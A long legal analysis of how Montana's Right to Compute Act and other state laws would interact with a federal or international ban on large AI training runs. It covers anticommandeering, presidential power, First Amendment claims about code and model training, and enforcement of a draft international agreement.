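The anticommandeering rule protects a state's refusal to carry out a federal programme. Congress can regulate people and companies directly, but it cannot order state legislatures or officials to carry one out.

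One of the main cases came from Montana. In 1993, Congress required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Jay Printz, the sheriff of Ravalli County, refused and sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress could not require him to run the checks. The FBI's own system took over the following year, so handgun buyers still faced background checks.

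*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to state legislatures. A 1992 federal law barred states from authorising betting on sports. When New Jersey tried to legalise it, the sports leagues sued. The Court held that Congress may not forbid a state to pass a law, just as it may not order a state to pass one. The Court added that Congress could ban sports betting itself.

Congress should therefore address a training ban to people rather than to states. "No state may permit a training run above 10^26 operations" would probably be unconstitutional, because it is an order to legislatures. "No person may carry out a training run above 10^26 operations" would not have that problem. Congress could not order Montana to repeal its Right to Compute Act either, but it would not need to. A ban on persons could also cover state-owned computers, such as a public university's, because Congress may apply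 a general rule to states as well as to private owners.

A state that opposed the ban could lawfully withhold several kinds of help:

| Help a state could withhold | What federal officials could do instead |
|---|---|
| Police officers for a search or an arrest | Use FBI agents and US marshals |
| Visits by state inspectors | Send their own inspectors, with a warrant if the operator refuses |
| Refusal of state permits to a site that plans a banned run | Ask a federal judge to stop the run itself |
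| Records of the site's power use | Subpoena the power company |

This kind of refusal is largely why marijuana shops operate openly in many states although federal law still forbids them. State and local police used to make most marijuana arrests, and federal agents cannot replace them. A ban on training runs at 10^26 operations would depend less on local help, because so few companies can afford such runs that a fairly small federal staff could watch every site. Local help would matter much more if better algorithms pushed the threshold down until thousands of ordinary server rooms could cross it.

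Congress could also pay states to help, as it does in many environmental programmes. It may attach conditions to the money, but may not threaten to take away so much existing funding that a state has no real choice.

### A bill that ordered non-cooperation

The Montana Legislature did not order anyone to withhold help from federal officials. The Act would probably not stop a Montana sheriff from lending deputies for a raid on an illegal training run, since it protects only lawful computing.

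Legislators who wanted to change this could look to Missouri. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 858*, which Senator Brattin introduced for the 2026 session, would re-enact the operative provisions of the gun law without some of the declarations that had doomed it. But a Missouri House committee voted 9 to 3 against a House bill to revive the law, according to Dave Workman, the editor of a gun-rights magazine. FastDemocracy's *HB 3070* (2026) dates the vote to 25 March.

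A computing version for Montana could have four parts:

1. No state or local body may spend staff time or money on enforcing a federal limit on AI training.
2. No agency may give federal officials confidential records about a computing site unless a court orders it.
3. No agency may refuse or cancel a permit because of a federal limit on training.
4. An agency that breaks these rules pays a civil penalty.

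Such a bill would have a good chance in court if it did not call the federal ban invalid. In *United States v. California* (2019), the Ninth Circuit largely upheld a California law that restricts police cooperation with federal immigration agents. Putting the bill in a separate statute from the Right to Compute Act would also help. Otherwise federal lawyers could quote the Act's finding of a fundamental right to compute and argue, as in Missouri, that the state was really denying the force of federal law.

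State laws would also have to avoid penalising private people for cooperating with federal officials. The trial judge in the California case blocked a rule that fined private employers for voluntarily letting immigration agents into their workplaces. A Montana bill that fined a data-centre landlord for admitting federal inspectors would probably fail for the same reason. Missouri exposed police departments to lawsuits for hiring former federal agents who had enforced the listed gun rules. A copy of that provision would probably fail too, because a state may not penalise people for having worked for the federal government.

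### Example: a Montana data centre defies a federal ban

Suppose Congress makes it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and gives a federal department power to inspect data centres. On 1 March, a company near Billings starts a training run on ten thousand chips and announces that Montana law protects its right to compute. At the speed assumed in the first section, the run will cross the threshold around 25 June.

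The wording of the federal law matters first. If it forbids only runs that have already passed 10^26 operations, the company commits no crime until late June, and officials who arrive in May can do little until then. A well-drafted ban would also forbid starting a run that the operator intends to take past the threshold.

Federal inspectors would then ask to see the site's logs, and if the company refused, they could get a warrant from a federal judge. Justice Department lawyers could ask the federal court in Billings for an emergency order to stop the run, which a judge can grant within days. If the company ignored the order, the judge could fine or jail its managers for contempt. The US attorney for Montana could also bring criminal charges. None of these steps requires a state official.

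The company could raise several defences:

- **The Right to Compute Act.** This fails because the Act disclaims any power over federal law, and the rifle case would defeat the defence even if it did not.
- **The run stays in Montana.** The company might use Montana power and promise to serve only Montana customers. Marbut made nearly the same argument about his rifles, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it.
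- **The company relied on state law.** A defendant can sometimes escape conviction if an official told it that its conduct was legal, but for a federal crime the Ninth Circuit requires the assurance to come from someone with federal authority. The company's mistake might still help if Congress punished only "wilful" violations. Federal officials could close that gap by sending the company a warning letter, as the firearms bureau did with Marbut.

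The company might instead ask a friendlier state judge in Yellowstone County to protect it from the inspectors. State judges have no power to issue such orders to federal officers, and the Supremacy Clause binds state judges too. A sheriff who sympathised with the company could refuse to let his deputies help the inspectors, but he could not arrest them. As the Fourth Circuit noted in the Virginia case, federal officers carrying out their duties in a state are not subject to that state's jurisdiction.

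The operator would have to base its remaining arguments on the US Constitution. The greater danger for the government is delay. If officials learned of the run only in July, they could punish the company, but the model would already exist and someone might have copied it.

### A ban by the president alone

The government's position would be much weaker if a president banned large training runs without a new statute, because a presidential order is valid federal law only if the Constitution or a statute authorises it. President Trump opposes binding limits, so such a ban would come only if he changed his mind or a successor disagreed with him.

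The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel during the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do so. In a separate opinion that judges still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

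Congress has not passed or clearly rejected a training ban, so a presidential order imposing one would probably fall in Jackson's uncertain middle group. It would be in a slightly better position than Truman's order seizing the steel mills, because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. But Congress's silence doesn't create a power, so government lawyers would need to find a statute that already covers training, and the most likely candidates all fit poorly.

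The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. An American company training its own model on its own chips in Montana may involve no such interest. Some AI companies have foreign investors, and government lawyers could point to them. In February 2026, however, the Supreme Court held that the statute did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, so judges would be sceptical of a claim that it implicitly authorises a ban on domestic computing.

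Export controls are no better suited to restricting domestic training. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can require licences to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. It can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. Officials could use that rule to stop foreign engineers from working on the largest training runs without a licence. This would seriously disrupt laboratories that employ many of them, but a company with only American staff could continue training.

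The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put defence orders first and allocate materials. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting requirement, and a president could probably use its information-gathering powers to issue a new rule requiring reports of large training runs without help from Congress. The Act would be a much weaker basis for a ban, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence and restricted the president's power to control how materials are distributed in the civilian market.

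Courts could rule quickly on a challenge. Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills on 8 April 1952. A trial judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court also ruled against him on 2 June, 55 days after the order. Even an unlawful ban might therefore stop a training run for several weeks, which could help in an emergency if Congress used the time to pass a statute.

Montana's Act could matter in such a case if state officials acted on the president's order. Suppose the president banned a training run at a data centre, and Montana's environment department then suspended the permit for the centre's backup generators because of the ban. If the order was void, the run would still be lawful and no federal law would justify the suspension. The company could sue the department in state court under the Act, and the department would have to show that the suspension met the strict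 test.

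## Whether the US Constitution itself protects AI training

Promoters of right-to-compute laws often say the laws only restate rights Americans already have. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute wrote that the right to compute "doesn't create a new right; it affirms an existing one". He compared it with freedom of speech, which the First Amendment protected before anyone imagined the internet. If he is right about the US Constitution, developers have a much broader defence than Montana's Act gives them, because a federal training ban would also have to pass whatever test the courts applied to the right.

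The claim also makes the state laws look less necessary, because developers in every state could rely on the Constitution. Barkley and Chinault reply that a right that seems implicit often needs stating once a new technology becomes a target. But they also warn that, without explicit laws, state licensing could make it illegal for universities and start-ups to train advanced models, which suggests that they don't trust the Constitution to prevent that.

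Property rights would give AI training little constitutional protection. Courts review most economic regulation leniently, and if a ban left a developer's chips idle, the developer could usually hope for compensation at most. A constitutional challenge to such a ban therefore depends on free speech.

### Publishing code

The argument that code is speech began with encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" it, which under the rules could include posting it online.

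In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to export encryption source code was therefore a prior restraint, meaning a rule that lets the government block speech before anyone hears it. Courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional, and this one failed because officials had unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

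The judges kept their ruling narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive or choose between strict scrutiny and a milder test, and they expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge Nelson dissented because he saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its export rules, and the larger panel never ruled. Lawyers can still quote the reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

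Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter that contained such code but required a licence for an electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. The Sixth Circuit accepted that national security can outweigh speech, but said the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the government had done so.

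Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that defeats the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld the ban on posting the program. The court considered the law content-neutral because it targeted what the program does, not what it tells a reader, and the law survived intermediate scrutiny.

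All three men wanted to publish something that other people could read. A cap on training would instead restrict running a program. A company could post its entire training program online, the kind of freedom Bernstein asked for, and still break the law by running that program on ten thousand chips for four months.

The code cases would matter more if Congress banned the publication of training methods or of a finished model's weights (the numbers in its file). Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect weights, since nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn an idea. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. But the court left that question open, so the precedent supports them less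 than they suggest.

### Producing outputs

Language models produce text, a familiar kind of speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from the technology think tank TechFreedom, begins by arguing that text is protected whether or not a person wrote it, because the Supreme Court has often held that Americans may encounter ideas and judge them for themselves.

*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, suggests that the speaker could be the user who wrote the prompt, the developer whose training choices shaped the answer, or the platform that published it. The article then says there is no need to identify one because courts have never required a human author. It cites the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which protected violent video games,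 including speech that arises when a player interacts with the game's characters.

Other scholars reject the premise. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user chooses the words. David Atkinson and two co-authors argued in 2025 that a model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not speech that readers have a right to receive. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, but not to treat the model itself as a speaker with rights.

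One trial judge has considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

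Even a clear ruling that model outputs are speech would not settle whether Congress can limit training. A cap on new training runs would not delete any text or stop people from using existing models. A user who challenged the cap would have to claim a right to receive outputs from a model that has not been built.

### Running a large computation

Some lawyers argue that AI training is itself expression. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this argument against Colorado's AI Act, which would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act". xAI said the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to fit the state's views. The federal government moved to join the suit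 on 24 April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, but the Justice Department based its claim on equal protection, not speech. No court ruled on either claim before Colorado replaced the Act with a milder law on 14 May, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, bases a related argument on a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In his account, the Pentagon wanted models that would assist with lawful domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Özden relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. He argues that making a model expresses values, because Anthropic trains its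 models on a written set of principles, and that the government cannot compel a company to make a model that expresses different values.

Both arguments are fairly strong against a law that dictates how a model should behave, but much weaker against a cap on training operations, because the cap applies whatever the developer's values are. Anthropic could train a smaller model on the same principles, so it would have to show that the model's size is part of the message. That would be hard to prove because the model is a file of numbers.

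Scientific American's 2023 opinion article *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* comes closest to this question. It discusses a hypothetical government ban on training models above a certain size, and it distinguishes writing software from running it. A programmer may express something by writing code for a driverless car, but running that code to drive the car through a city is not speech. Supporters of a cap on model size would argue that a training run is not speech either. Opponents would answer that people use generative models mainly to make prose, images, music and video, so a cap would limit expression far more than incidentally.

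Two Supreme Court precedents help the opponents. In *Brown*, the Court said it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. A developer would argue that training is the creation stage. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper. The tax exempted each publisher's first $100,000 of supplies a year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. A compute threshold also restricts an input and affects only a few large companies.

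The comparison with the newspapers is limited because Minnesota singled out the press and offered no good reason for treating it differently from other businesses. A training cap, by contrast, would apply equally to a model that writes essays and one that predicts protein shapes, and Congress would justify it by the danger of the most powerful systems.

### Which test a court would apply to a cap

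If Congress banned training runs above 10^26 operations and a developer sued in federal court, the developer's best claim would be free speech. The outcome would probably depend on the level of review the court applied.

The government would first argue that the First Amendment does not apply. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials closed a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court applied no free-speech test, although the closure stopped the sale of books, because prostitution expresses nothing. The judges in Bernstein's case likewise noted that an ordinary building-permit law is not a rule about speech, even though it could delay a newspaper's printing plant. On this view, a training cap limits the use of machines and electricity. The developer's best answer is that training determines much of a language model's output, whereas a printing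 plant can print anything.

**Intermediate scrutiny.** A court could avoid that dispute, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law raised a First Amendment issue. They upheld it under intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on some 170 million American users, a goal unrelated to what people posted. They also deferred to the government's predictions about how China might use the data.

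*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) also helps the government. The Court voted 6 to 3 to apply intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, because the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny because the law applied to sites on the basis of their content. A cap on operations does not mention content, so intermediate scrutiny would be easier to justify.

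Courts use a four-part version of intermediate scrutiny for laws that restrict conduct with some expressive element. It comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. Applied to a cap, the questions would be:

1. **Does Congress have the power to pass the law?** Yes, under the commerce power.
2. **Is the interest important?** Preventing a catastrophe clearly is, but the government would need evidence that the danger is real. Warnings from the heads of the AI companies would help.
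3. **Is the interest unrelated to suppressing expression?** Yes, if Congress is worried about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The answer is less clear if it is worried about propaganda.
4. **Does the law restrict more speech than it needs to?** The cap would leave smaller runs, existing models and published code alone. The developer would propose safety tests instead, but a gentler alternative does not defeat a law under this test unless it would serve the purpose about as well.

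A temporary cap backed by a record of expert testimony would probably survive constitutional review. A permanent one would be harder to defend, especially if better algorithms made the threshold a poor guide to danger. The TikTok decision is also an imperfect precedent, because the justices stressed its narrowness and relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app. An American developer would point out that no foreign government controls it.

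To get strict scrutiny, the developer would argue that Congress is really targeting what models can say. This argument would be easier to make against some bans, such as the Sanders–Casar bill's limit on capability, because officials would presumably judge a model by reading its answers. Mark and Scher warn that a court could find even safety tests content-based if examiners check whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon.

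The government very rarely wins under strict scrutiny in speech cases. In *Paxton*, the majority said that the Court had upheld only one speech restriction under it, the ban on helping terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). *Holder* may still help the government because, as Mark and Scher note, the justices did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court would accept the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more easily than the more abstract risk that people lose control of AI.

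Of the three, intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely for a plain cap on operations. It lets a judge take the speech argument seriously without deciding whether a training run is speech. No court has yet ruled on such a cap, though, and a badly worded one could face strict scrutiny.

### Bans, licences and reports

Mark and Scher, whose paper supports government control of dangerous AI, think outright moratoriums would "riskily stray toward classic prior restraints" if the First Amendment protects AI development. The government can justify a classic prior restraint only by proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a trial judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published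 similar information.

Mark and Scher therefore prefer licences, provided that Congress writes clear standards, makes officials decide promptly, allows appeals to a court and requires the government to justify any refusal. Sanders and Casar would be wise to attach all four conditions to the charters in their bill.

But a ban on training doesn't fit the prior-restraint label well. The magazine's editors had an article ready to print, whereas nobody knows what a model will write before it is trained. If a court treats a training run as conduct, a flat cap may be legally safer than a licence, because a licence lets officials decide whose model may exist. Bernstein won largely because officials had that kind of discretion. The label would fit much better if the government tried to stop researchers from publishing a training method.

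Reporting duties raise a separate problem, because a law that makes a company say something regulates its speech. xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering at least twelve topics, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, according to *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that reprints much of his ruling. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products, so he applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had presented evidence.

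xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed in July in support of the law. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an AI policy non-profit, said that month that it expected a decision later in the year.

The appeal could make reporting rules harder to defend. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, note that the Ninth Circuit has already blocked two other California disclosure laws under strict scrutiny. One required social media companies to report how they handle topics such as hate speech, and the other required online services to assess risks to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgments.

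An enforceable training ban could mostly follow that advice. The number of chips at a site, the operations performed and the power consumed are all facts. Congress would run a greater risk if it made developers publish their opinion of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. It could reduce the risk by having developers send those opinions to an agency in confidence instead.

### State findings in federal court

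A developer challenging a federal ban might cite the Montana legislature's finding that free expression includes a right to use computers. The developer could use it as evidence that Americans regard computing as expression, and to argue that the Constitution protects computing as an unwritten fundamental right, separate from speech. Courts accept such rights only if they are deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition, and lawyers often count state laws to show this. A single state's statute from 2025 would be very weak evidence of a tradition, and Mark and Scher do not expect AI rules to raise this kind of claim.

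The Montana legislature's finding would not bind the judge. The legislators were interpreting their state's constitution, not the First Amendment. Federal courts decide what the US Constitution means, and the Supreme Court has the last word. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court held that even Congress could not use a statute to change what religious freedom means under the Constitution. Montana's legislature has no more power to redefine free speech. Congress would also write its own findings into a training ban, and courts would give those much more weight on questions of national security.

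Bernstein's lawyers submitted sworn statements from cryptographers and programmers explaining how they use code to share ideas, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. That evidence was more persuasive than a legislative finding. A developer who wanted a federal judge to treat a training run as expression would need witnesses who could explain what the run itself communicates, and to whom.

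## Whether state law could obstruct an international training agreement

A federal ban on AI training would override Montana's Act, and so would an international ban that Congress had written into federal law. But presidents sometimes commit the country to an agreement years before Congress acts on it, and sometimes Congress never does. Until Congress acts, state law can prevail, so how much it could obstruct an international limit on training would depend largely on how the United States adopted the limit.

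### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They would hold back superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. Their rules depend on the size of the training run:

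- Above 10^24 operations, training is banned.
- Above 10^23 operations, further training of an existing model is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a new run needs a report in advance, including the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, no approval is needed.

The main ban starts at a tenth of the compute threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The ten thousand chips described in the first section would reach that level in about 28 hours. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that much compute.

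The threshold is low partly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of about 1.2 × 10^22 operations four years from now would match a run of 10^24 operations today. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes training much more efficient.

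To enforce the limits, governments would track chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities it has declared to a new international body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. Few households own that much hardware, but a company of CubCloud's size could easily own three ordinary eight-chip servers, which would exceed the limit if they were in one building.

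Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move to a monitored building, where their owners could use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether anyone was using the chips for banned training. If one country suspected a secret site in another, it could request a "challenge inspection". The United States and China would both have to agree, and the host country would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

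MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title in conference proceedings in July. An earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used "treaty" where the later versions use "agreement". The change in wording does not determine the document's legal status, because American law offers several ways to adopt a binding agreement, whatever its title.

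### Three ways to adopt it

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 voted, approval would take 67 votes, so the 56 Democrats in the new Senate would need eleven Republicans to join them. The House doesn't vote on treaties, but it does vote on any statute needed to carry one out.

**A congressional-executive agreement** needs only an ordinary act of Congress. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate this way in 1993 by 61 to 38, short of the two-thirds a treaty requires. Congress also used a joint resolution to approve the 1972 interim agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers. A training agreement would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. The same act could approve the agreement and make large training runs a crime, so enforcement would not depend on state law.

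**A sole executive agreement** rests on the president's own powers. It is the quickest kind of agreement to make and the easiest for a later president to abandon. A 1961 statute requires a treaty or an act of Congress for commitments that limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Government lawyers could argue that AI chips are not armaments, but this would be harder to argue for the military's own data centres, which the MIRI draft also covers.

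All three need a president who wants the agreement, because Congress cannot negotiate one itself.

### How the courts have treated international commitments

Missouri once tried to stop federal officials from carrying out a treaty. In 1913 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds, and two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued the federal game warden, claiming to own the wild birds within its borders.

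Missouri lost 7 to 2 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress may pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty, even on a subject it could not otherwise regulate. A Missouri statute claimed ownership of the migratory birds at issue, but Holmes gave that little weight because the birds "yesterday had not arrived, tomorrow may be in another State". A Montana claim based on the legislature's finding of a right to compute would be no stronger, and AI models can also be moved quickly out of state.

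Congress seldom needs its power to implement treaties, because its commerce power is so broad. It would need the treaty power again if the Supreme Court adopted Justice Thomas's narrow reading of the commerce power. But a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights, as the plurality opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) explained, so a developer could make the same free-speech arguments against a treaty-based ban as against any other.

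Judges may also read a treaty statute narrowly. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the property of her husband's lover, and federal prosecutors charged her under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction in *Bond v. United States* because Congress had not clearly indicated that it meant the statute to cover such a local crime. Chief Justice Roberts did not trust federal prosecutors to use a broad statute with restraint, according to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* notes that three justices would have gone further and held that the treaty power did not let the federal government punish her.

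A training run on ten thousand chips is not a local matter, but a start-up in Bozeman with three servers and no plans to train anything large might seem closer to a local matter. If Congress wanted the start-up to register its chips, it should say so in the statute and explain that someone could combine many small clusters for a banned run.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) matters most for the period before Congress acts. Texas police arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder and did not tell him he could contact his consulate, although a 1963 treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court, ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas's highest criminal court refused because Medellín had raised the issue too late under the state's rules.

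The Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6 to 3. It accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the international court's ruling. But it held that the treaties behind that duty only committed the government to act, and that Congress had not turned them into law that judges could enforce. Nor could the president do that on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August.

The MIRI draft has the same form. Each country "agrees to ban and prohibit" large runs and to pass whatever statutes it needs to punish banned research. If the Senate consented to the treaty but Congress had not passed a statute to carry it out, a Montana company could lawfully start a run the treaty bans. It would not need the Right to Compute Act, because no American law would yet forbid the run.

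Presidents have sometimes overridden state law without an act of Congress. California required insurers to disclose details of policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Clinton agreed with Germany that a German foundation would handle such claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that California could not enforce its law because it interfered with the president's policy, even though the agreement did not expressly override state law.

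The federal government could cite *Garamendi* if Montana fined data centres for admitting foreign inspectors. The case would help much less in stopping a training run, because setting aside a state law does not by itself forbid a company to use its own computers. In *Medellín* the Court also said that its earlier rulings on executive agreements of this kind involved a narrow set of circumstances, the settlement of civil claims against foreign governments or nationals.

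### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best precedent for a training agreement. It bans something that private companies could make and sends international inspectors into private plants. Because it is not self-executing, Congress had to pass a statute before it bound anyone inside the United States, as Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) explains. The process was slow:

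1. The United States signed the Convention in January 1993.
2. The Senate consented in April 1997 by 74 to 26 and attached 28 conditions. The president ratified it the next day.
3. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998.
4. The Commerce Department issued rules for industry at the end of 1999.
5. International inspectors began visiting commercial plants in 2000.

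The country was therefore bound for about three years before it could give inspectors the access it had promised. Congress and federal agencies caused the delay, not state law.

An AI agreement would face limits like those on Chemical Weapons Convention inspections in the United States. If a company refuses to admit inspectors for a routine visit, federal officials must get an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The Implementation Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. No country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so there is little practical experience with the method that Scher and colleagues borrowed for secret sites.

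An American judge could issue a warrant within the 24 hours the MIRI draft allows, but the government would have to show why it suspected the site. If the suspicion came from Chinese intelligence, the Chinese government might not want to reveal its source. This problem comes from the Fourth Amendment, so it would arise in every state.

States weren't needed to inspect private plants, but they influenced how the Army destroyed its own chemical weapons. Congress left state environmental rules in force, so the destruction plants needed state permits. After local opposition to burning the weapons, Congress stopped funding incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado in 1996 and had the Army look for alternatives. Those two sites finished last, and the United States completed the work in July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. Technical problems and costs also contributed to the delay, but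 local politics had the most influence where the treaty required new buildings.

### What a training agreement would need in the United States

The table applies that experience to the main tasks in the MIRI draft.

| Task | Who could do it | Does it depend on state or local help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban runs above 10^24 operations | Congress, federal prosecutors and federal courts | No |
| Find large data centres | Federal officials using sales records, satellite images and power data | No |
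| Find clusters of a few dozen chips | Federal officials, with tips and subpoenas | No, but local records and police would help |
| Register chips and approve transfers | A federal agency | No |
| House clusters that have to move | Owners of monitored buildings | Yes, where new buildings need zoning, power connections or state permits |
| Monitor data centres continuously | Federal and foreign inspectors | No |
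| Carry out challenge inspections | Federal officials and foreign inspectors, with a warrant if the owner refuses | No, though local police could help secure the site |
| Monitor chip factories | A federal agency and foreign inspectors | No |
| Restrict research | A federal agency | Little, although state universities employ some of the researchers |

Small clusters are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by the tenth. Their appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although the draft agreement requires countries to register all of them within 120 days. A state that refused to share its records could make that deadline even harder to meet. But the large sites that matter most for the training ban would already be monitored.

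Relocating chips requires the most cooperation. Scher and colleagues say countries may have to build more data-centre capacity to hold the relocated clusters. They suggest the American government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Congress could also put the chips in existing sites or on federal land, where local zoning would not stop the project. Otherwise, an operator would need permits while voters in many counties are trying to keep data centres out.

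### Where a right-to-compute law would matter

A right-to-compute law could help the agreement by making it easier to bring private chips under supervision. If a Montana county's moratorium blocked a new monitored data centre, the operator could sue under the Act, just as the owner of an ordinary one could. Having inspectors watch the machines would not affect the operator's right to sue.

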